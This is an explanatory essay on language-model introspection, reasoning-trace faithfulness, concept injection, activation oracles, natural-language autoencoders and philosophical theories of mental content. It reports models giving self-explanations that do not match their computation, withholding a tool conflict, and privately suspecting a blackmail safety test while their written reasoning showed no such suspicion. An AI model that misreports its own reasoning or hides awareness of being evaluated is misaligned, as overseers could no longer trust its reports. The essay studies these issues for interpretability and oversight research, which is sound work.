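*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against calling the text a model writes before its answer "thoughts". These intermediate tokens may help simply because adding them to the prompt makes a correct answer more likely to follow. Nothing in training requires them to mean what a reader takes them to mean. On this view, the word "thoughts" encourages people to trust an answer because the text before it looks sensible, and to mistake a longer text for harder thinking.

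The maze results are strong evidence that text can be useful without being valid reasoning, but weaker evidence about what Claude or GPT writes. The maze transformers had never learned a language, so their tokens had only the meaning the maze task gave them, while a large language model has learned from a huge amount of text how one English sentence relates to the next. Researchers can test whether a model depends on the content of its reasoning by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) used this test and found that the answer depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

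### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

People can also ask a model how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation for 36 + 59 with the attribution graph for the same problem. The graph has separate paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit. If the size estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

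When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found no sign of this procedure in the graph. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them. Training to predict text rewards a good explanation of addition and a correct total, but doesn't require the explanation to match how the model computed the total.

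The graph doesn't fully describe how Haiku adds, but its parallel paths are so unlike carrying a 1 that filling in a few missing details wouldn't make the explanation match. Jack Lindsey, who led the study, told Scientific American that people may not know how they do sums in their heads either. He also guessed that when someone asks Claude about its conscious experience, "more likely than not, it's making stuff up".

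### Injecting a concept

A model that gives a false explanation of how it adds may still be able to report some of its internal states. To test this, researchers need a state whose content they already know, and in 2025 Lindsey devised a way to create one (Quanta Magazine, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, 2026). In this method, called concept injection, researchers use steering to add a known concept to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it notices anything.

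Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspection:

1. The model's description of its state must be accurate.
2. The description must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned to say so fails this condition.
3. The influence must run inside the network. A model that sees it has written about the sea five times and concludes that it is thinking about the sea has only read its own output.
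4. The model must represent the fact that it is in the state, instead of just turning the state into words.

The fourth condition is the hardest to test. If researchers stimulate the concept "love" in a model and ask what it is thinking about, it may start with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because that has become the most likely next word. Lindsey therefore asked a yes-or-no question first. Stimulating "love" makes the word "love" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes" more likely.

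To obtain a vector for a word, he recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

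Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial Claude models never claimed to detect one. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, but that is well below the 20 percent success rate.

Lindsey tested whether injection simply made Claude more inclined to say yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answers no, and it didn't say yes more often. He also tested whether Claude said yes just to have a chance to mention the concept, by inviting it to talk about any concept it liked if it had detected nothing. It still detected 18 percent of the injections in 50 trials.

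Most attempts failed. After an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At higher strengths, it often wrote about the concept without noticing anything wrong, or produced nonsense. It also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

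In another experiment, closer to an ordinary situation, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer as though Claude had written it. In the next turn, Claude usually called the word an accident. But if he also added the "bread" vector to the activations from before the word, Claude was more likely to say it was intended. Claude's account of what it had meant to say therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

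### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey's main result combines detection (saying that something is there) with identification (saying what it is). Lederman and Mahowald (2026) separated the two in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected an injection in 54 percent of coherent trials at the best layer for detection, but it identified the right concept in at most 14 percent at any layer.

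Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 percent. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If a model could partly detect the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it.

Identification was also easier to change than detection. Lederman and Mahowald sometimes replaced the model's previous reply, "Ok.", with the concept word, for example "Bread." This raised correct identification by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, it identified the concept far less often. They conclude that the model uses one mechanism to detect that something is unusual and then another to guess what it is. Injecting a concept makes the model likely to talk about it,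 so some of its guesses will be right without any introspection.

They compare this with a 1977 theory about people by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In the version Lederman and Mahowald describe, people can notice something unusual in their own mental processing, but then make up an explanation of what it was.

Lederman and Mahowald's control questions show that even detection is fragile. At a layer and strength where detection was high, Qwen also answered yes in 29 percent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it answered yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At the best layers, it answered yes to the real question more often than to any of the controls, so Lederman and Mahowald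 still think the effect is real. But at a poorly chosen layer, much of what looks like detection is just a tendency to say yes to such questions.

### How a model could detect an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects injected concepts. In the middle and later layers, some features act as gates that favour the answer "no" by default. An injection activates earlier features, which differ between concepts but suppress the same gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

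The ability to detect an injection seems to come from training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40 percent of trials with one and about 42 percent of trials without one, so its answers didn't distinguish the two. Another open model, OLMo, still couldn't tell the trials apart after learning to imitate good answers. It could do so only after developers trained it on preferred and rejected answers.

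Training can also suppress the reports. When the researchers removed a direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11 to 64 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 percent. They suggest that assistants learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this habit hides detection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-weight Qwen model denied injections in its text even though an injection changed the probabilities it gave to answers. Lederman and Mahowald found the same in trials where their models answered "no". In the middle layers, the injection often multiplied the odds of "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000, but later layers reversed this.

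A denial is therefore poor evidence that the model registered nothing. But the finding also weakens the case for trusting self-reports, because what the model reports depends heavily on how developers trained it to talk about itself.

### Introspection or an alarm?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a simpler explanation of detection. In Lindsey's experiment, altering the model's activations also puts the model in an unusual state. A model that detects anything unusual would therefore give the same answers as one that specifically detects changes inside the network.

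To separate these possibilities, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not intervene on its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought in this condition. The researchers then had the models choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no intervention. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

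Singh and his co-authors also object to experiments in which a model learns to predict labels calculated from its own activations. In one, the labels depended on a probe's output while the model read descriptions of right and wrong actions. A model could predict these labels without looking inward, by noticing which actions were wrong. When Singh and his colleagues broke the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

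These results show that detection alone can't establish Lindsey's fourth condition. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large would detect many injections without representing anything about its own state. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't rule out introspection in models. A model could be aware of a concept and be wrong about how it got there, just as a person can know that a tune is running through their head without knowing whether they heard it or made it up. The researchers also couldn't test Claude Opus 4.1 in this way, because its activations aren't public.

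*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) responds with a harder task, in which a model must say where in the text the researchers injected something, or answer "none". The study found one group of internal components, called a gate, that affects whether the model reports an injection, and another, called a router, that affects which position it names. When the researchers switched off the gate, supplying the position information wasn't enough to make the model report it. If the model translated the injection directly into a position, it would not have needed the gate. The study argues that anomaly detection could be the first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it.

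This rules out the simplest mechanism, but a smoke alarm with a separate switch and a panel of room numbers also has two stages, and few people would say it represents its own state. Adding more stages doesn't settle whether any of them represents the model's state as its own. That depends partly on what counts as representing, which is a philosophical question.

Small models may not be able to detect changes to their own computation at all. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights. The researchers altered one part of a model's computation and asked the model what had changed. They compared its answers with those it gave after sham changes, and after random changes that disrupted the output equally, so that a model couldn't succeed just by noticing damage. No model's reports were accurate enough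 to count as detection. The positive results come from larger models, so these findings limit the claim that models can detect such changes but don't contradict it.

Models also rarely volunteer that something is wrong. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) swapped a word in a model's answer while the model was still writing it. All 19 models registered the change, in that they gave lower probabilities to the text that followed, but almost none said that anyone had tampered with the answer. If they mentioned the odd word at all, they blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. These explanations were wrong, though sensible for a model that had never encountered this kind of tampering.

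### Networks that answer questions about activations

Researchers can train a second model to read a model's activations instead of asking the model about itself. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in English. For example, a researcher could give the oracle an activation from the middle of a conversation and ask whether the model that produced it believes the user is a doctor.

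*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle started as a copy of the model it would read and was trained on about a million examples. Some examples were questions about a conversation or the instructions behind it, and others were yes-or-no classifications. In the rest, the oracle predicted the words before or after the point in the text where the activation came from. The researchers knew the right answers because they had the original text. Training took little compute, about 10 hours on one high-end chip for an eight-billion-weight Qwen model.

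This method of training and checking has a weakness, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and then answer the question from that text. Suppose an activation encodes only the words "The keys to the cabinet". An oracle could recover the words, infer that the subject is plural, and answer correctly, even if the first model had never represented grammatical number. Probes that learn the task themselves pose the same problem, but it is worse here because the oracle is a complete language model and can infer a great deal.

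Oracles also give vague answers and invent details. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better conversational examples, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger signal from the activations. These changes only partly solve the problems. Researchers also can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer, which excludes the ones they most want to ask, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested.

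### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural-language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, doesn't need questions with known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has to describe an activation and then rebuild it from the description, but the description is a passage of English. One network, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes an explanation. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and produces a copy, *ĥ*. Training tries to reduce the squared distance between them:

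L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Both networks began as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activation came from. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received such an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of the text up to the relevant token. The verbalizer then wrote several explanations for each activation, and training favoured those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation more accurately. At the same time, the reconstructor learned to make better use of the explanations. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from writing text too unlike ordinary prose.

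The researchers score the copies by comparing their error with that of always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the copies give 0.15, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, so the explanations don't capture everything in the activation.

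A false explanation can still get a good reconstruction score. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the text mentions King Jungjong" whenever the text is about Korean historical records, and never otherwise. The reconstructor can learn which activations go with that sentence and reproduce them well, even if none of those texts mentions the king.

### Checking the translations

The two networks could also have developed a private code, in which the choice of words carried information unrelated to their meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so they depend mostly on what the explanations mean. But a false detail, such as an invented king, would survive all of these changes, so the test can't detect it.

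Editing an explanation is more informative. The researchers returned to the couplet about grabbing a carrot, this time with Opus 4.6, and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and steered Opus by the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, the edit worked about half the time, usually giving a line that ended in "mouse" or "house".

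Since the new explanation contained the word "mouse", the edit may just have made that word more likely. The experiment with odd and even numbers avoids this problem. The explanations mentioned that even numbers earned a reward, although Opus itself never mentioned it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered Opus by the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the change must have come from how Opus used the altered information.

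Other methods can also support an explanation. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph contained features for a number ending in 91 before the tool's result, and these influenced the answer more than the features for 92. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, and the researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies.

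In one safety test, Opus had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning showed no suspicion about the scenario, but the explanations decoded from its activations described it as constructed to manipulate the model. Researchers can't directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect that belief. Signs of suspicion were more common in test conversations than in ordinary use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. They also changed as predicted when the researchers steered Opus's awareness of being tested.

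The comparison with ordinary use has a weakness similar to text inversion. The verbalizer began as a copy of Opus, so it could recover the gist of a conversation and then infer on its own that the conversation looked like a test. Steering is a better check because it changes the activations without changing the conversation. The method did produce few false alarms on ordinary coding sessions. The researchers examined 50 explanations per conversation and flagged the conversation if even one showed suspicion. They flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. If 1 percent of explanations had shown suspicion by mistake, independently of one another, they would have flagged about 40 percent of conversations.

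### When the translation invents things

Some claims in an explanation are about the text the model was reading, so anyone can check them, and many are false. Broad claims about the subject are more often right than names or supposed quotations, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to identify individual errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes in the explanations, form hypotheses from them, and check those hypotheses by other means.

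These error rates may not apply to claims about what a model is thinking. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, does not call implausible explanations false. If the text is a baking recipe and the explanation is about dogs, the explanation is probably wrong, but the model might represent dogs while reading about cakes. In a similar case, the J-lens detected Claude working out a sum while copying a sentence about a painting.

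*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how well a monitoring model could use explanations to tell the true account of an activation from false ones. When the false accounts described activations from other conversations, the model chose the true account in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it chose the true account only 56 to 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. An explanation can therefore be specific enough to identify one activation among many and still be little help in judging whether a particular claim about that activation is true.

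This follows from the training objective, which rewards words that distinguish one activation from another. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that longer training makes explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details, whereas Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The two studies used different models and measures, so the disagreement may not be about the method itself.

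To fix this, Chen has the reconstructor predict the whole range of activations that fit an explanation instead of a single one. Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation is one number. One explanation fits −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the original objective scores them equally even though their ranges differ. In tests on three families of open models, Chen found that the new objective kept the explanations as useful and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

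In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the autoencoders' explanations could reveal hidden knowledge, a silent fabrication, or the influence of a misleading hint. The explanations improved on every test early in training, but further training made them worse on some. They reduced the number of false claims and improved the results with changes to the method, including letting the autoencoder use several layers and positions at once.

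## Whether an activation is about anything: theories of mental content

When an autoencoder's explanation mentions a king who appears nowhere in the text, the explanation is wrong about the activation. To be a thought in the full sense, the activation itself must also be able to be wrong about something. Someone who mistakes a nail in the ceiling for a spider falsely believes that a spider is there. Philosophers call what a state is about its content, and the content determines what would make the state correct or mistaken.

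Correlation alone doesn't give a state content. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses the standard example of smoke, which carries information about fire because fire causes it. If the smoke comes from a smoke machine in a theatre, someone in the audience may wrongly conclude that there is a fire, but the smoke hasn't misrepresented anything. A successful probe shows that an activation correlates with a property, as smoke does with fire, but this alone doesn't show that the activation is about that property.

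The main theories of content disagree about what a state needs, besides correlation, to be about something. Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude's direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", which changed its answer about the number of legs. Suppose the "spider" direction is also active when Claude reads "The spider crawled the web overnight and indexed every new page", where "spider" means a program that collects pages for a search engine. The theories differ on whether this activation is mistaken.

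### Information and causes

In 1981, the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain content in terms of information. By his definition, a state carries the information that something is true only if the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions. Suppose the spider direction is active for 1,000 texts, of which 990 are about the animal and 10 about search engines. The probability that such a text is about the animal is 0.99, not 1, so the direction carries only the information that the text is about either the animal or search engines.

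This definition leaves no room for error, because a state can't carry false information. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Dretske answered that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so it can be wrong afterward. A neural network has an unusually clear learning period, because its weights stay fixed once training ends. If the direction was active only for the animal late in training, its later response to the search program is an error. Researchers could check this by running late checkpoints on the training text and examining everything that activates the direction. But a single exception would change the content, and features in real models often have exceptions.

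Other philosophers require only that a state raise the probability of what it represents. If 1 percent of all texts are about spiders, the direction meets this condition, since it raises the probability from 1 percent to 99 percent. But it also raises the probability that the text is about silk, legs or insects, so it would have far too many contents.

Causal theories explain what a state is about by what causes it. Jerry Fodor's version allows for error because some causes depend on others. Painted mules can make people think "zebra", but only because zebras do, so the thought is about zebras. The spider direction would likewise be about the animal if search programs activated it only because the animal did, and not the other way round. That is plausible, since the program is named after the animal. To test it, researchers would have to show that the direction would stop responding to programs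 if it stopped responding to the animal, but not the reverse.

Fodor also held that a genuine representation must affect what the system does. The swap from "spider" to "ant" shows such an effect, which probes can't show.

### Structural resemblance

A map represents a city partly because the distances between its marks match the distances between places. On structural theories, mental states represent in a similar way, because the relations among them mirror relations in the world. The spider direction would need to be correctly placed relative to other directions, for example closer to the direction for scorpions, which are also arachnids, than to the one for ants.

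Patel and Pavlick (2022) looked for this kind of structure in GPT-3, a model trained only on text. They gave it some colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen mixes. Even when the examples were all reds, GPT-3 could use them to predict the codes for blues. They also tested it on rotated versions of the colour space, to check that it hadn't simply memorised published codes. This evidence comes from the model's answers, whereas Abdou and colleagues (2021) examined the vectors that language models compute for colour words and found that their arrangement partly matched the similarities people see between colours.

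One structure can match many things. If red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta are spaced evenly around a circle, turning the circle halfway puts red where cyan was but leaves the distances between the colours unchanged. The distances alone therefore can't show which point stands for red. GPT-3's handling of compass directions illustrates this. Patel and Pavlick gave it small grids with a single 1 among zeros and asked for the compass direction of the 1. After a few examples, it could also do this with rotated grids. It had learned how north relates to east, but it needed the examples to work out which way was north.

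On a structural theory, a model makes an error when it arranges its representations wrongly. For example, a model that placed spiders among the insects would misrepresent how animals are related. It is less clear why the response to the search program would be a mistake, because the directions are arranged the same way whichever text the model is reading.

### What a state is for

In 1984, Ruth Millikan proposed explaining error as a failure of function. On her account, a state's function is whatever explains why natural selection preserved it. A heart's function is to pump blood, so a heart that stops beating fails to perform it. Similarly, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe neurons in the visual cortex that evolved to detect edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

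Theories of this kind are called teleosemantic, and they can differ on what a state's function is. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects and makes the toad snap at them. Karen Neander focuses on what produces the state and concludes that it represents such objects. Millikan focuses on the systems that use the state. Snapping helps a toad only if it catches food, so on her view the state represents food. If a toad snaps at a rolling pellet, its perception is correct on Neander's account and mistaken on Millikan's.

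The spider direction raises the same choice. If the earlier layers have the function of responding to words such as "spider" and "web", they worked correctly when they activated the direction for the search program. But suppose the later layers use the direction to predict words about legs and silk. This helps only if the text is about the animal, so judged by this use, the activation is an error.

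In Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, functions can come from learning as well as natural selection. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) shows how the theory could apply to neural networks. Shea looks for robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised, and for internal states whose correlations with the world help explain why the behaviour succeeds. A state is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks.

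Training might supply a function because it preserves weights that reduce error. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that natural selection works on random mutations, while gradient descent changes weights in the direction that lowers error. They don't think the difference matters, since both processes establish what counts as success. The best evidence about a particular direction's function would come from its history during training. Researchers could remove the direction at successive checkpoints and measure how much worse the network becomes at predicting texts about spiders. Bayazit and colleagues made similar estimates for features involved in verb agreement.

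A well-known objection to historical theories of content uses a 1987 thought experiment in which Donald Davidson imagined lightning creating an exact physical copy of him by chance. On a strictly historical theory, the copy's states would have no content at first, even though it would behave just as he did. Likewise, if a random number generator happened to produce Claude's weights, the resulting network would give the same answers but, under such a theory, represent nothing. Some people reject these theories for this reason, while others accept the result.

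### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns ideas shared by many of these theories into experiments on language models, without proposing a new theory of content. She treats her three criteria as building blocks rather than a strict definition.

| Criterion | What it requires | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | Train a probe and test it on new inputs |
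| Use | The network uses this information for its task | Make the property harder to read from an activation, and see whether the output gets worse |
| Misrepresentation | An activation can be wrong about the property | Take an input the network handles badly, move the activation towards the true label, and see whether the output improves |

The first test has an exact form. Let *Z* be the property and *h* the activation. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is the uncertainty about *Z* minus the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known:

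I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

A probe's average cross-entropy error can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains about a property once the activations are known. If half the texts are about spiders, the initial uncertainty about whether a text is about spiders is 1 bit. A probe with an average error of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about that property.

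The second test is harder because nobody knows how later layers read the activation. An intervention might stop one probe from working while those layers can still read the property in another way. Harding therefore requires the intervention to make the predictions of every plausible probe for the property less certain. She suggests that plausible probes should be small, and perhaps linear. Probes for other properties should give roughly the same predictions as before. Nobody can check every probe or every other property, so real experiments can only approximate this standard, and Harding treats the strength of the evidence as a matter of degree.

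The output also has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is given "the man with the children" and assigns "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If removing information about grammatical number changes this to 50 percent each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead assigns "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, its prediction has changed, but it still predicts a singular verb.

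Harding's third test tries to correct a network's mistake, whereas most of the interventions described earlier pushed a network from a right answer to a wrong one. In her invented example, the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that probes identify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the result supports the suspicion. In the search program example, researchers would move the activation from the animal towards the software and check whether the model stopped predicting words about silk.

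Not everyone thinks the third criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its test for representation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes. But the experiment is useful because the researcher has to say in advance what the activation got wrong. Few edits would fix a particular mistake by accident, whereas damage to a network can worsen its output for many reasons.

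### Goldstein and Levinstein's argument

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from the leading theories of content, without trying to settle which theory is right, and argue that language models meet all of them. Four are already familiar: internal states must carry information, affect behaviour, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selective process. They rely heavily on the probes and edits in Othello-GPT for the first two conditions. They cite the work on colours and directions for the third, and training itself for the fourth.

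The fifth condition, also from Fodor, is that internal states must influence one another and behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Some evidence comes from comparing how people and GPT-4 decide what to call an object. In one story, Jane ties a bundle of cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses it for another spill. Whether people call it a mop depends partly on what Jane made it for, but more on its physical form and how John uses it. Musker and Pavlick (2023) found that GPT-4's judgements followed a similar pattern. Because they had examined only its answers, they were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 has an internal model of causes. Goldstein and Levinstein think that other studies of activations make that conclusion more plausible.

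If the argument works, a sceptic can't reject representation in language models just by choosing a different standard theory. Its weakness is that the evidence for different conditions often comes from different models and different states. A theory that combines information with function requires a single state that carries the information and was preserved in training because it does. Othello-GPT's board directions come fairly close to meeting this requirement, because the same directions encode the board and affect the moves. The swap shows that the spider direction affects the answer, but nobody has traced that direction's training history.

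Goldstein and Levinstein concede that some of the conditions are a matter of degree, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. They also discuss failures such as the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to give "B is A". They suggest that representations in such cases may be present but very complex and dependent on context. That may be true, but it would be too easy to explain away every failure this way. The suggestion needs evidence that the model uses the same representation when it succeeds and when it fails.

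They consider the evidence for representation strong, but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act.

### Spiders, or words about spiders?

Training kept the spider direction because it helped the model predict words such as "web" and "eight". If content depends on function, the direction may be about when those words are likely rather than about spiders. This is one way to understand Bender and colleagues' 2021 charge that language models are "stochastic parrots".

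Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can help a model predict text. Representing some physics, for instance, helps it predict the next word in a physics textbook. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever increases reproduction, yet it produced neurons in the visual cortex that represent edges. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a model was trained to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does.

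Shai and colleagues (2024) found support for the reply when they trained transformers on symbols from an artificial process with hidden states. For example, if a hidden switch is equally likely to be in position A, where it prints X nine times out of ten, or position B, where it prints X half the time, then after one X the probability of A is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 64 percent. The transformers saw only the symbols, but their residual streams encoded such probabilities for the hidden states. Learning to predict a sequence can therefore lead a network to represent the process that produces it.

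Ordinary text, however, comes directly from a person with opinions and only indirectly from a spider. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human feedback helps, because it can make the model's task involve the world, for example when people prefer accurate answers. States that help the model get facts right would then have the function of tracking those facts.

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, points out that defenders of this reply still have to show that training selects for states of the world, not merely for what people say or believe about them. Harvestmen, for example, look like spiders, and many people call them spiders, though zoologists don't. If the people who rate a model's answers share the popular view, training will favour a spider direction that is also active for harvestmen. That activation is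 an error if the direction represents spiders, but not if it represents what people call spiders.

Some training doesn't rely on human opinion. For example, developers may reward a model for writing code that passes a test. This reward depends on whether the program works, so the reply is stronger for features that track software bugs than for features that track spiders.

The abstract outlines three possibilities. Existing theories of content might apply to networks as they are, which it describes as unlikely. They might apply after changes, which it describes as plausible, though it is unclear which changes would work. Or networks might need their own theory, although that could turn out to be a modified version of the existing ones.

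### Reference without perception or action

Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word in Chinese. Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to argue that symbols need a connection to something other than symbols. Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar point about language models. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to imitate one of them. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing to it.

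Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a system senses would not by itself solve the problem, because linking a word to an image only connects one representation to another and leaves open what makes the image about anything. They say the connection that matters is referential grounding, which links a representation to the thing it represents. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes. A network trained to predict these recordings would have rich sensory representations but, like a language model, would learn only from other people's contact with the world. If we think this network can represent spiders, it is hard to see why a lack of direct contact should stop a language model from representing them.

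Goldstein and Levinstein point out that language models are causally connected to the world, though indirectly. Spiders cause people to write about them, and the writing shapes the model. Representation also doesn't always require direct causation. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because falling pressure causes both. They also think the octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

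They add that the objection doesn't apply to models that process images. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models have become more multimodal since 2023 and that more of them are now part of systems that use tools. But on their account, neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. A photograph of a spider is also something a person made, and a network that matches photographs to captions could have the function of tracking photographs rather than spiders.

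These replies show that a lack of perception doesn't rule out reference, but they leave open what the spider direction refers to, because the causal chain from spiders to the model also includes people's ideas about spiders and the word "spider". Choosing among these requires a further condition, such as function, which brings back the doubt about what training selects for. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is what matters here, but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

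In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a related argument that the sentences a model writes have no meaning, because the model lacks the necessary intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window", for example, could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they argue that the speaker's intentions settle which it is. Even if they are right, the model's activations could still have content. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. The sentences may not mean anything coming from that person, but the person still has beliefs and desires.

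### Does the interpreter supply the label?

Researchers name a direction "spider" after looking at some of the inputs that activate it. The name may fit those inputs and still be wrong. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but was responding to a watermark. All the horse pictures in both the training and test data had the watermark, so the classifier's high scores didn't reveal the problem.

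Researchers can address this problem by testing cases that fit one candidate label but not another. A picture of a horse without a watermark would have shown that the classifier was relying on the watermark. For the spider direction, researchers could try an octopus, which has eight legs but spins no web, and a silkworm, which spins silk but is an insect. They can also check whether an edit has the effects that the label implies. Budding cites Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If a label correctly predicts such different effects, the interpreter has not merely invented it.

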